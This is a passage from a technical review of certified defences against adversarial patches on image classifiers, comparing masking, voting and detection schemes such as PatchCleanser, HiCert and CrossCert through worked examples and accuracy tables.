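In the first round, "cat" gets three votes and "dog" gets one, so A is the only dissenter. A hides the patch and gives the right label, "dog". But one of its second-round predictions is "fox", so PatchCleanser discards A. With no dissenter left, PatchCleanser returns "cat" through its default exit, and nothing distinguishes this label from any other it returns.

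Without the attack, the classifier labels all four one-mask copies "dog", and the agreed exit returns the right label. The image therefore counts towards clean accuracy but not certified accuracy.

The label "fox" is the network's own mistake on a half-hidden dog, not something the attacker caused, and a prediction of "teapot" would have done the same damage. But an attacker who knows the network can search for such mistakes in advance, place the patch accordingly and choose which label the defence returns.

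### Why the exit does not tell the user enough

The default exit can return a label with the full guarantee. Suppose the clean image has two-mask correctness, and the patch changes only the copy under D to "cat". D is then the only dissenter, and its second round includes the copy with A and D, which is still "dog", so D fails. The default exit then returns "dog", as the theorem requires.

The confirmed exit can also return a wrong label. Take again the image that the network mislabels "fox" when A and C are both applied, but with a different patch. The network still labels the copies under B alone and D alone "dog", but the patch makes it output "fox" for C alone, C with B, and C with D. "Dog" wins the first round three to one, with C in the minority. In C's second round, the copy with A is labelled "fox" because of the network's mistake, and the other three are labelled "fox" because of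 the patch. Since all four labels match, PatchCleanser returns "fox".

For the agreed exit to return a wrong label, the network itself has to misclassify only the copy under A. If it labels that copy "fox", the attacker only has to make it label the copies under B, C and D "fox" as well.

A clean image with two-mask correctness always leaves by the agreed exit, because the network labels all its one-mask copies correctly. So if an image leaves by another exit, either someone has attacked it or the original was not certified, or both. The exit does not show which, and any of these can also be true of an image that leaves by the agreed exit. In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues attach a warning to the default exit, but they first change the second round.

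In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) write that none of the classes should be trusted when no dissenting prediction passes the second round of masking. They then note that PatchCleanser returns the majority class anyway. Their caution makes sense for someone who can see which step returned the label, but PatchCleanser's user sees only the label.

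The theorem also puts no constraint on the labels of uncertified images. Xiang and colleagues show this with a faster variant that replaces the second round with a series of pairwise comparisons. Each comparison applies two masks with different labels to the image together, and the network's prediction determines which mask is kept. The same two-mask condition guarantees the correct label, so certified accuracy is identical. Clean accuracy is lower, because a mask with a wrong minority label can be selected without passing 36 checks. The two algorithms therefore have the same guarantee but return different labels for some uncertified images.

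### Which images fall outside the guarantee

An image fails the two-mask condition when the network misclassifies it with some pair of masks applied. Saha and colleagues show examples in which the masks cover the whole object, and no classifier can certify such an image with those masks. In other examples, a person could still recognise the object from what remains visible, but the network misclassifies it. Training can reduce failures of this second kind.

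Training can greatly change how many labels a defence certifies. Xiang and colleagues first tested PatchCleanser on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with a network that had never seen masked images in training. The defence labelled 96.6% of clean images correctly, but only 0.9% were certified. After training on images with random squares blanked out, the same kind of network had a clean accuracy of 96.9% and a certified accuracy of 65.3%. An operator who looked only at clean accuracy would have had almost no sign that the first version guaranteed so few of its labels.

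Random squares are often too easy, so Saha and colleagues look for the mask that most degrades the network's predictions, keep it, look for the most harmful second mask, and train on the result. This takes 71 runs of the network per image, compared with 666 for a search through all pairs. On ImageNet, this training raised certified accuracy against a patch covering 3% of the pixels from 58.1% to 62.3%.

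The share of correct labels without a guarantee also depends on the number of masks. PatchCleanser can use four masks instead of 36, but each must then be 128 pixels wide instead of 64 to cover any 32-pixel patch. On 5,000 ImageNet images, this change made it more than eight times faster and lowered clean accuracy only from 83.8% to 82.7%, which a user would hardly have noticed. Certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, so the share of images with a correct label but no guarantee rose from about 22% to 38%.

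The share of images certified also varies widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of some ImageNet classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of screens and of Appenzellers, a breed of dog. It generally certifies a smaller share of images of small objects, because a mask can cover them completely. An operator whose system must recognise a particular class should look up the figure for that class rather than rely on the average.

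The guarantee depends on the attack the defender planned for. Against two square patches of 1% each, certified accuracy on a sample of 500 ImageNet images was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. If the attacker's patch is larger than the defender assumed, or has a shape the masks do not cover, the guarantee does not apply to any image.

### Recovery by voting

Voting defences limit how much of the evidence a patch can affect. Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, cuts the image into small overlapping pieces, such as vertical strips. The network labels each piece from its pixels alone, and the defence returns the label with the most votes. A patch can change only the votes of the pieces it touches.

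Let Δ be the largest number of pieces that any allowed patch can touch. In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues give the condition for a certificate as

(votes for the leading label) − (votes for any other label) > 2Δ.

The factor of two arises because each vote that moves from the leader to a rival reduces the lead by two. If the lead is exactly 2Δ, the attacker can force a tie.

Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, and the defence uses 224 strips, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. Each strip is 19 pixels wide, and the patch is 32 pixels wide. The patch can touch 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so the lead has to be more than 100 votes to guarantee the label.

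In one image, "dog" gets 160 votes, "cat" gets 50 and other labels share 14. At worst, the patch moves 50 votes from "dog" to "cat", and "dog" still wins by 110 to 100, so no patch of that size can change the answer.

In another image, "dog" gets 140 votes, "cat" gets 60 and other labels share 24, so "dog" leads by 80. If the patch moves 50 votes from "dog" to "cat", "cat" wins by 110 to 90. The defence returns "dog" before the attack and "cat" after it, both in the same way as it returned the guaranteed label.

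The second image may still be safe. The 50 strips that a patch touches lie next to each other, and the attacker gains nothing from those that already vote "cat". If 30 of the strips in some position vote "dog", 10 vote "cat" and 10 vote for something else, a patch there can at most narrow the vote to 110 for "dog" and 100 for "cat". The condition on the lead ignores where the votes are, so it can fail for an image whose label no patch could change.

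Unlike PatchCleanser's condition, a voting defence's condition does not refer to the true label. The system already counts the votes to choose a label, so the lead is available for every image. In their standard form, however, these defences return only the winning label and discard the count. What a large lead proves when the image may have been attacked is a separate question.

### The gap between clean and certified accuracy

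A narrow strip often shows too little for the network to recognise anything, and the first version of derandomized smoothing labelled fewer than half of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its successors Smoothed ViT, ViP and ECViT use vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small squares and are better at classifying images with many squares missing.

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a masking defence that avoids running the whole network for every mask. The defence runs the early layers once and applies the masks to their output, so only the later layers have to run again. This works only if the patch has not already affected the entire output. The early layers therefore combine information only within small groups of squares, such as one column of a 14-by-14 grid.

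That restriction makes the masks larger. A 32-pixel patch can touch three of the 14 columns, so each mask has to cover three full columns. Two masks can hide six columns, or 43% of the image, while two of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks hide at most 16%, so fewer images pass the two-mask test.

The figures below are all for ImageNet and a 32-pixel square patch. The last column is the share of correct clean-image labels that no guarantee covers.

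| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Correct labels without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 68% |
| Smoothed ViT | 73.2% | 38.2% | 48% |
| ViP | 75.8% | 40.4% | 47% |
| ECViT | 78.6% | 41.7% | 47% |
| PatchCleanser, original paper | 83.9% | 62.1% | 26% |
| PatchCURE, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.6% | 25% |
| PatchCURE, fastest setting | 78.3% | 44.2% | 44% |
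| PatchCURE, MRCert comparison | 81.4% | 53.4% | 34% |

PatchCleanser's figures are now mainly of historical interest. They benefited from extra training data, and Xiang, Wu and colleagues got 82.5% and 61.1% when they repeated the test without it. In that test, PatchCleanser processed about two images per second and the fastest version of PatchCURE processed 190.

The last row comes from the MRCert paper, in which Zhou and colleagues compare their masking defence with PatchCURE, which they call the state of the art. They chose a middle setting for PatchCURE, so the gap of 28 percentage points partly reflects a choice of speed over certified accuracy. Even in PatchCURE's most robust setting, a quarter of the correct labels have no guarantee.

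The gap is wider for images that show several objects. Jacob and colleagues apply PatchCleanser separately to each question of the form "is there a dog in this picture?". They measure average precision, which summarises how reliable the positive answers are as the system is made to find more of the objects. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, average precision was 85.3% on clean images, but they could guarantee only 44.9% under attack. Many objects in these scenes are small, so the masks often hide them.

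### What real attacks do to the unguaranteed labels

Most images in the gap could in principle be safe but hard to certify. Experiments with actual attacks give some idea of how many are unsafe.

Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, of which 63.6% were certified. With one random patch position and 100 optimisation steps, PatchCleanser labelled 77.2% of the images correctly, and the undefended network 1.7%. With ten positions and 200 steps, the undefended network labelled none correctly and PatchCleanser 69.9%. That is only about six points above its certified accuracy, even though the researchers had optimised the patches against the undefended network rather than PatchCleanser.

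Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test for MRCert on 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE's accuracy under attack was 62.2%, compared with 81.4% on the clean test set. Their attack also ignored the masking procedure and targeted only the underlying network, but it still removed about 19 of the 28 percentage points between clean and certified accuracy.

An attacker who took the masks into account could probably do better, for example by looking for pairs of masks like A and C. The certified figure limits how much better such an attacker could do. Until someone shows otherwise, an operator who expects attacks should assume that most of the labels returned without a guarantee are vulnerable.

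### Should a defence always answer?

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to always return a label so that an attacker could not force it to abstain. Minority Reports, their example of a defence with this weakness, raises an alert whenever the labels for masked copies of an image differ. An attacker who cannot get a wrong label past this check can still trigger the alert on every image. A person can take over in some applications, but not in a fully driverless car.

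They also argue that always returning a label lowers certified accuracy only slightly. They gave both defences the same masks and adjusted Minority Reports until its clean accuracy was about 84%, like PatchCleanser's. Both then had a certified accuracy of around 60%, even though Minority Reports guarantees only a correct label or an alert. In its strictest setting, Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of 74.3%, but its clean accuracy fell to the same figure because an alert on a clean image counts as an error.

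Another reason to answer is that, when nobody is attacking, a fallback label is more often right than wrong. Of every 100 clean ImageNet images, PatchCleanser leaves about 38 uncertified and labels 22 of those correctly. Even if a system could identify all 38, refusing to label them would lose 22 correct labels to avoid 16 wrong ones.

Suppose an attacker has altered every image, and every image without a guarantee gets a wrong label. Out of 100 images, PatchCleanser returns 62.1 right labels and 37.9 wrong ones. Minority Reports in its strictest setting returns 25.7 wrong labels, and the attacker forces an alert on the other 74.3 images. Compared with PatchCleanser, those alerts replace 12.2 wrong labels but also 62.1 right ones, so they are worth using only if an alert is less than about a sixth as harmful as a wrong label.

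For many uses it will be worse than that, which supports Xiang and colleagues. But the opposite could be true in their example of a driverless car. Stopping unnecessarily is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, while reading a stop sign as a speed limit can kill someone. Even without a driver, the car has other options, such as slowing down or relying on a map.

In the argument about forced alerts, the alternative to an alert is the right label. That is true for a certified image, but on an uncertified one the attacker may be able to force either an alert or a label of their choice. A defence that always returns a label prevents forced alerts, but it may still let the attacker choose the label on these images.

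Even where answering is the better policy, a defence can still return information about how it chose the label. PatchCleanser already records which exit produced the label, and a voting defence already computes the winning label's lead. Reporting these would take no further runs of the network and would not change the label. MRCert also answers every time, falling back on the network's label for the unmasked image when all its tests fail, but it reports with each label whether that label is certified.

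## Defences that warn instead of recovering the label

A detection defence against patches returns the network's label for the image as it arrived, and adds a warning if the image fails a check. It does not try to recover the label the image would have had without the patch. For some images, it can guarantee that no attacker can cause a wrong label without triggering a warning.

### Agreement checking

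The simplest check labels the received image and a copy of it under each mask in a covering set, then warns if any copy's label differs from the original's. With 36 masks, this takes 37 runs of the network, and there is no second round of masking.

Let F be the network, M the mask set and x a clean image with true label y. The condition for certifying x is

F(x ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

If this holds, every attack that produces a wrong label triggers a warning. To prove it, suppose an attacker turns x into x′ with one allowed patch, and F(x′) is not y. Some mask h in M hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ h and x ⊙ h are the same image, which the network labels y by the condition. This label differs from F(x′), so the defence warns.

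PatchCleanser requires the classifier to give the right label under every pair of masks because it has to determine which masked copy's label is correct. Agreement checking only has to detect that the copies disagree, so it requires the right label under each mask on its own, and more images meet that condition.

The masks also leave most of the picture visible, which helps with small objects. Huang, Ma and Li (2021) shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels across to 20 and padded them back to full size. The certified accuracy of derandomized smoothing, which votes over narrow strips, fell from 51.9% to 1.0%, while that of their own detection defence, *PatchCensor*, fell from 88.9% to 66.6%.

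### What silence proves

If the defence gives no warning, either the label is right or the clean image did not meet the certification condition. The user cannot tell which, because checking the condition requires the clean image and its true label.

If the clean image did not meet the condition, the absence of a warning does not guarantee that the label is correct. Suppose a defence uses four masks, A to D, and the network labels a clean picture of a dog "dog" under B, C and D but "fox" under A. The attacker places a patch where A will cover it, and designs the patch so that the network outputs "fox" for the whole image and for the copies under B, C and D. Because A hides the patch, the network still outputs "fox" for that copy too. All five labels agree, so the defence returns "fox" without a warning.

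The attacker cannot choose the label freely, because it must match the network's mistake under A. But masks often cause confusions that matter. Zhou and colleagues describe a German 50 km/h sign that a network reads as 100 km/h under some masks. They made a patch that removed the disagreement, so the check gave no warning about the wrong speed. Their attack tool succeeded in the same way on almost all the ImageNet images that agreement checking could not certify.

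Huang and colleagues suggest using certified accuracy to indicate how far to trust a label that passes the check. If 67% of images are certified, an attacker can cause wrong labels without warnings on at most 33% of all images. But this does not mean that 67% of the labels that pass the check are right. An attacker who alters every image may trigger warnings on the certified 67% and get wrong labels without warnings on the rest, in which case every label that passes the check is wrong.

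### Four designs

Agreement checking warns about a clean image if even one masked copy is misclassified. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), the first masking-based detection defence, reduces these false alarms by grouping masked copies. It hides a square two pixels wider than the patch and moves it one pixel at a time, so that a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring positions always hides the whole patch. A block votes for a class only if all nine of its copies agree, and the defence warns if two blocks vote for different classes. A single misclassified copy therefore stops a few blocks from voting but doesn't trigger a warning.

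A block that doesn't vote weakens the defence, though, because if that block hides a patch, there may be no sign of the true label. The defence certifies an image only if every block votes for the true class. In the full version, a block votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, leaving out the lowest of the nine scores, reaches a threshold. On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, a high threshold gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while a low one gave 78.8% and 77.6%.

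Moving the square mask one pixel at a time takes 676 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image and would take more than 36,000 for a 32-pixel patch on a standard ImageNet image. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) avoids these repeated runs by masking the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Each feature depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. The defence computes the features once and repeats only the final classification step for each mask.

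PatchGuard++ also ignores low-confidence disagreement. It warns only if the network gives a masked copy a different label with confidence (the probability assigned to that label) above a threshold τ. This reduces false alarms but makes certification harder, because every copy must get the correct label with confidence above τ. Suppose τ is 0.8 and the copy that hides the patch gets the correct label, "dog", with confidence 0.6. If the attacker makes the network output "cat" for the whole image and all the other copies, the defence ignores the "dog" label and returns "cat" without a warning. On ImageNet, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%.

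PatchCensor returns to plain agreement checking, but with a vision transformer. It masks squares of the transformer's 14 by 14 grid by stopping the rest of the network from using them. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most 3 by 3 squares, so 144 masks cover every position. Without retraining, PatchCensor certified 67.2% of ImageNet images against such a patch.

In *ViP*, Li, Zhang and Xie used the same check with a masked autoencoder, a transformer that handles masks better because it is first trained to fill in missing parts of images. Certified accuracy rose to 74.6%. They also tried full-height bands as masks, which need far fewer positions. Against patches of up to 17 pixels, the bands cut the time per image from 0.92 seconds to 0.11, while certified accuracy fell only from 77.7% to 74.5%.

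ViP can also detect attacks that use two patches. It covers both with one large window that wraps around the edges of the image. For two patches of up to 17 pixels each, the window hid 81 of the image's 196 squares, and certified accuracy was 42.0%.

Most of the improvement since PatchGuard++ came from better networks. Zhou and colleagues tested PatchGuard++'s rule and agreement checking on the same masked autoencoder, with the same 36 masks. PatchGuard++'s rule at τ = 0.5 certified 61.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 39.0% on its original network, and agreement checking certified 69.3%.

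The clean accuracies in this literature are not all comparable. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ count a clean image as correct only if it gets the right label without a warning. PatchCensor and ViP count every clean image that the network labels correctly, even if it triggers a warning. Under the stricter count, the clean accuracy of agreement checking would equal its certified accuracy, because a correctly labelled clean image gets no warning only if all its masked copies also get the true label. The masked autoencoder's clean accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 69.3%.

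### Every wrong label or every changed label

Researchers disagree about what a detection defence has to detect. For McCoyd and colleagues and for Xiang and Mittal, it must warn about every attacked image with a wrong label:

if F(x′) ≠ y, then the defence warns about x′.

PatchCensor and ViP guarantee a warning about every attacked image whose label has changed:

if F(x′) ≠ F(x), then the defence warns about x′.

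The second guarantee only requires the masked copies of the clean image to agree with the network's own label, even if that label is wrong. The two definitions differ only when the network misclassifies the clean image.

Zhou and colleagues argue for the wrong-label definition using a case like the following. A network mistakes a sign warning of a cliff for one that lifts the speed limit, but its labels for masked copies of the clean image differ enough to trigger a warning. An attacker then adds a patch that makes the network give every copy the same wrong label. The changed-label definition does not require a warning here because the network's final label is the same as before the attack, although the driver now gets a dangerous label with no warning.

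If the classifier gives every masked copy of a clean image the same wrong label, the image passes the changed-label test and the defence returns that label without a warning. An attacker does not need to alter the image.

One reply is that a security guarantee should cover only what attackers cause. In the ViP paper, Li and colleagues call an attack "harmless" if it triggers no warning, because it has not changed the prediction. Huang and colleagues accept that the network may misclassify every masked copy, but attribute such errors to its limited ability. This is reasonable when the classifier already gave the wrong label without a warning before the attack, but not for the cliff sign, where the attacker removed a warning that the user would otherwise have received. An attacker who knows the network can also look for signs that it already misreads.

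With a 32-pixel patch, 73.5% of clean ImageNet images passed PatchCensor's check, but only 67.2% both passed and had the right label, so about one in twelve of the images that passed was misclassified. When Zhou and colleagues applied the wrong-label condition to the 8,751 ImageNet images that their network misclassified, agreement checking certified only one.

Readers can't tell from certified accuracy which definition a defence uses, because it counts only images with the right label, and the definitions are equivalent for those images. In the earlier CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues themselves defined certified detection as catching every changed label.

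### HiCert's two rules

Agreement checking cannot certify an image if even one masked copy gets a wrong label. HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, certifies many of these images by also using the network's confidence in each label. They noticed that wrong labels on masked copies of ImageNet images tend to have fairly low confidence. If a mask hides the patch, the attacker cannot change that copy's label or raise its confidence.

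Let c be the network's confidence in the label it returns. HiCert warns about a received image z if, for at least one mask m,

F(z ⊙ m) ≠ F(z) or c(z ⊙ m) < τ.

It is therefore silent only if every masked copy agrees with the whole image and has a confidence of at least τ. HiCert certifies a clean image x with true label y if, for every mask m,

F(x ⊙ m) = y or c(x ⊙ m) < τ.

The network may therefore mislabel a masked copy, as long as its confidence in that label is low. Like agreement checking, this test requires the clean image and its true label, so a deployed system can apply only the warning rule.

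Suppose x meets the certification condition and an attacker adds a patch to it, producing x′, which the classifier mislabels. Let h be a mask that hides the patch. Then x ⊙ h and x′ ⊙ h are the same image, so the classifier gives them the same label and confidence.

- If that image gets the true label y, it disagrees with F(x′), and HiCert warns.
- If it gets any other label, its confidence is below τ by the certification condition, and HiCert warns whether or not the label agrees with F(x′).

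This example reuses the earlier dog image, with τ = 0.8. Under A, the network labels the clean image "fox" with a confidence of only 0.35. The attacker again puts the patch where only A hides it.

| Mask applied | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| None | dog | fox |
| A | fox, 0.35 | fox, 0.35 |
| B | dog, 0.95 | fox, 0.99 |
| C | dog, 0.92 | fox, 0.99 |
| D | dog, 0.97 | fox, 0.98 |

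The attacker has removed the disagreement, so agreement checking returns "fox" without a warning. The 0.35 remains because A hides every pixel the attacker controls, so HiCert warns. Moving the patch does not help the attacker. If B hides it, the copy under B is still labelled "dog", which disagrees with any wrong label for the whole image.

If the network had been 85% confident in "fox" under A, HiCert could not have certified the image, and the same attack would have succeeded without a warning.

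HiCert can also certify images that the network misclassifies, because the proof does not assume that the network labels the clean image correctly. An unaltered image counts as one of its own possible attacked versions, so HiCert warns about every certified image with a wrong label, even if nobody has attacked it. At τ = 0.8, HiCert certified 93.8% of all ImageNet images, including about two thirds of those the network misclassified.

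### What the threshold costs

HiCert ignores low confidence when τ = 0, which makes it the same as agreement checking. With τ = 1, it certifies every image but also warns about every image, so the guarantee is worthless. High certified accuracy alone therefore does not show that a detection defence is useful.

In the example, HiCert certifies the picture of the dog but also warns about the clean version, because the copy under A gets a different label from the rest. The same happens with every correctly labelled image that HiCert certifies and agreement checking does not. By definition, such an image has a mislabelled masked copy, which is enough to trigger a warning. HiCert also warns about images whose copies are all labelled correctly if any copy has confidence below τ. At τ = 0.8, it warns about nearly half of the clean ImageNet images that the network labels correctly.

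PatchGuard++ ignores any copy whose confidence is below τ and cannot certify the image, while HiCert treats such a copy as grounds for a warning. If τ is 0.8, for example, this applies to a copy labelled "dog" with confidence 0.6. On the masked autoencoder, 42.4% of ImageNet images had the right label and only correct, confident copies. These are exactly the images that PatchGuard++ can certify at that threshold, and the only correctly labelled clean images on which HiCert does not warn.

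Zhou and colleagues have safety-critical uses in mind. At a checkpoint where inspectors would otherwise examine every bag, a warning adds no work, and the system saves work on the other bags. Warnings about every second road sign would be a much bigger problem for a driverless car.

### Certified accuracy

Zhou and colleagues compared the rules on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), using a masked autoencoder each time. They resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels. The patch was 32 pixels wide for ImageNet and GTSRB and 35 for CIFAR-100.

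| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network on clean images | 82.5% | 90.2% | 97.5% |
| Certified by PatchGuard++'s rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| Certified by agreement checking | 69.3% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Certified by HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| Certified by HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 88.4% | 91.7% |

The rows for certified accuracy include images that trigger a warning when clean. On ImageNet, HiCert at τ = 0.8 certifies almost every image the network labels correctly. The remaining gap is widest for traffic signs, even though the network is most accurate on them. Huang and colleagues also found traffic signs difficult, and point out that a sign usually fills most of its picture, so a mask is likely to hide an important part of it. Fine-tuning on images with missing squares raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy on GTSRB from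 40.9% to 70.3%, but on ImageNet only from 67.2% to 69.4%.

HiCert's results also depend on how a network behaves when only part of an object is visible. An ordinary vision transformer labelled 81.7% of clean ImageNet images correctly. With this network, HiCert at τ = 0.8 certified 70.1% of images, compared with 64.9% for agreement checking. More than a tenth of all images were therefore labelled correctly but had a masked copy that the network labelled wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.8. With a ResNet, an older type of network with a clean accuracy of 80.4%, HiCert certified 73.6% and agreement checking certified 55.9%.

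HiCert runs the network no more times than agreement checking does, because the network computes a confidence along with each label. With 36 masks, it took 155 milliseconds per image. Using four larger masks cut the time to 20 milliseconds and hardly changed the share of images certified, but caused somewhat more warnings on clean images.

HiCert also certified 80.2% of a sample of ImageNet images at τ = 0.8 against two square patches that together covered 1% of the image. Each patch was about 16 pixels wide, close to the size for which ViP certified 42.0%. HiCert's rule explains only part of the difference, because HiCert also applies two separate masks to each copy, which hide less of the picture than ViP's single window.

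Zhou and colleagues looked at images that HiCert could not certify even at τ = 0.9. One shows a combination lock, which the network classifies as a padlock with a confidence of 0.95 when a mask hides the dial. Another is labelled "flagpole" but also shows a church. When a mask hides the flag, the network classifies the image as "church" with a confidence of 0.96, which is a reasonable label for what remains visible. An attacker who covers the flag with a patch could therefore try to get the label "church" without triggering a warning, and a threshold high enough to prevent this would trigger warnings on most clean images.

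## Attaching a warning to a recovered label

Recovery defences correct labels and detection defences give warnings, but neither does both. In the CrossCert paper, Zhou and colleagues propose getting both by comparing two recovery defences. They also explain why the more obvious approach, returning PatchCleanser's label with a warning whenever the masked copies disagree, doesn't work.

### Why recovery and detection conflict

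PatchCleanser mainly corrects labels when masked copies of an image get different labels, which is exactly when agreement checking issues a warning. Suppose a clean picture of a dog has two-mask correctness, and an attacker adds a patch that makes the network output "cat". The copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the label "dog", so PatchCleanser recovers "dog", but the disagreement between the copies also triggers a warning. If the picture had lacked two-mask correctness and PatchCleanser had returned "cat", the user would usually have seen the same warning. Users therefore can't tell from the warning which labels to use.

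Making the warning rule less sensitive can break the detection guarantee, because the copy whose mask hides the patch may be the only sign of the attack.

ViP, the detection defence from Li and colleagues, also offers certified recovery, but as a separate task that hides far more of the image at a time and requires the winning label to lead the vote by a wide margin. Although ViP does both in one framework, it does not attach a useful warning to a recovered label.

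### Comparing two recovery defences

The simple version, CrossCert-base, runs two different recovery defences on the received image. It returns the first defence's label, g₁, and warns if the second's label, g₂, differs. The guarantee depends on which of the two defences certifies the clean image x. A defence certifies x if it provably gives the same label to every image in A(x).

| Certified by | Labels of the clean image | Result of any allowed attack |
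|---|---|---|
| Both | Same | Label unchanged, no warning |
| Both | Different | Label unchanged, always a warning |
| First only | Same or different | Label unchanged, perhaps a warning |
| Second only | Same | Label unchanged, or changed with a warning |
| Second only | Different | No guarantee |
| Neither | Same or different | No guarantee |

If both defences certify x, an attack cannot change either label, so it cannot change whether the two labels agree.

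If only the first certifies x, the returned label is safe. But an attacker may be able to change the second label and so cause a warning about a label that is still correct.

If only the second classifier certifies x and both classifiers give the clean image the same label, then g₂(x′) = g₂(x) = g₁(x) for every attacked version x′. The two labels for x′ therefore differ exactly when the first has changed. CrossCert-base warns when they differ, so it warns if and only if the returned label has changed.

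That argument holds only if the two defences agree on the clean image. Suppose the first defence correctly labels a clean image of a stop sign "stop" and the second labels it "speed limit". The disagreement triggers a warning. If an attacker then changes the first label to "speed limit", the defences agree and the warning disappears, even though the second defence's label was certified throughout.

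When neither defence certifies x, an attacker may be able to make both return the same wrong label. Two copies of one defence would always make the same mistake and never produce a warning, so the two defences need to fail on different images. Zhou and colleagues therefore use PatchCleanser as the first defence and a voting defence, which fails under different conditions, as the second.

### Unwavering certification

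Zhou and colleagues call the guarantee in the table's first row unwavering certification. A clean image x is certifiably unwavering if

g(x′) = g(x) and the defence does not warn about x′, for every x′ in A(x).

This implies certified detection under the changed-label definition, because a certifiably unwavering image has no attacked version whose label has changed.

Unwavering certification answers the objection from Xiang and colleagues that an attacker can force a warning on every image. No allowed patch can trigger a warning on a certifiably unwavering image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-service passport counter, which could match a traveller's face with a certified photo without raising a warning, even if the face is partly injured or covered.

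The definition does not require the label to be right. If both defences misread a cliff warning as the end of a speed limit, and both certify that answer, CrossCert is certain to return the wrong label without a warning. Zhou and colleagues report certifiably unwavering accuracy, which counts only images whose label is correct. For the images it counts, CrossCert is guaranteed to return the right label without a warning under any allowed attack.

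### A default exit that means something

CrossCert-base compares only the two final labels, so it misses attacks that make both defences return the same wrong label. In the earlier example, the network labels a dog "fox" when masks A and C are both applied. An attacker can place a patch where only A hides it and make PatchCleanser return "cat" through its default exit, which it takes when no dissenting mask passes the second round. If the voting defence gives the clean image 140 votes for "dog", 60 for "cat" and 24 for other labels, a patch touching 50 pieces can make "cat" win there too. Both defences then return "cat", and CrossCert-base gives no warning.

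Attaching a warning to every label returned through the default exit would catch this attack. But the original PatchCleanser can also return a guaranteed label through that exit, as it did with "dog" in the earlier example where the patch changed only the copy under D. A warning there would break the unwavering guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues therefore revise the second round. When the first-round labels disagree, the revised PatchCleanser tries every mask as a first mask, including those whose copies got the majority label. In the example with D, it also tries A, which hides the patch. All of A's two-mask copies get the label "dog", so PatchCleanser returns "dog" through the confirmed exit, and the label needs no warning.

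The same thing happens on every image that PatchCleanser certifies. Let h be a mask that hides the patch.

1. If the first-round labels disagree, the algorithm continues to the second round and tries each mask until one passes.
2. Every two-mask copy that includes h is the same for the clean and the attacked image, so it gets the certified label.
3. The mask h therefore passes, and the algorithm never reaches the default exit.
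4. If another mask passes before h is tried, its copies all have one label. One of those copies also has h applied, so that label is again the certified one.

Zhou and colleagues found the same clean accuracy with the original and revised algorithms in every test, and conjectured that the two always return the same label. The conjecture is true. Each second round includes the case where the same mask is applied twice, so a mask can pass only with the label it produced in the first round. A majority mask and a dissenter cannot both pass, because the image with both masks applied would then need two different labels. Both algorithms therefore return the dissenter's label if a dissenter passes, and the majority label otherwise.

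The revision can therefore change which exit an image takes, but not the label it receives. If an image now leaves by the default exit, and any attack on it stayed within the assumed bounds, PatchCleanser could not have certified the original image. The revision adds computation for images whose first-round labels disagree, because the algorithm may have to try all 36 masks instead of only those whose labels differ from the majority.

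### Ruling out a shared mistake

The full version of CrossCert warns if its two recovery defences return different labels or if the revised PatchCleanser uses its default exit. It can also certify detection for some images that neither defence certifies for recovery, by checking whether any single patch could push both to the same wrong label.

For each patch position P, the test lists the wrong labels that an attacker could make each defence return. For PatchCleanser, only labels returned without a warning matter. An attacker can make it return such a label w only if the network gives w to the clean image under some pair of masks, possibly the same mask twice, that together hide P.

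- At the agreed exit, all the one-mask copies have the label w. One of them hides the patch and is identical to the corresponding copy of the clean image.
- At the confirmed exit, some mask's two-mask copies all have the label w. One of them includes a mask that hides the patch, and again the clean image has an identical copy.

The attacker can thus choose only among mistakes that the network makes on the masked clean image.

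For the voting defence, the attacker controls the votes of every piece that touches P. A wrong label w is possible only if

(votes for w outside P) + (number of pieces touching P) ≥ (votes for the original label outside P).

This is more precise than the usual condition on the lead, because it takes account of where the votes are.

Each list also includes the defence's original label, since an attack may change one defence's label but not the other's. CrossCert certifies detection if, for every position P, no label can appear on both lists except the one the first defence gave the clean image. The test needs the clean image but not its true label.

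In the dog example, neither defence certifies the image on its own. A patch can make PatchCleanser return "fox" and the voting defence return "cat". If "fox" is the only wrong label under any pair of masks, PatchCleanser can return "cat" only through its default exit, which triggers a warning. The voting defence can never return "fox", because even if all 24 of the other votes were for "fox", a patch could raise the "fox" total only to 74, while "dog" would keep at least 90. Every attack that changes the returned label therefore triggers a warning.

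This test raised certified detection accuracy on ImageNet from 61.07% for CrossCert-base to 63.15%, using a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, from 68.47% to 78.74% against a 0.4% patch. Unwavering accuracy was the same in both versions because it still requires both defences to certify the image with the same label.

### How many images each guarantee covers

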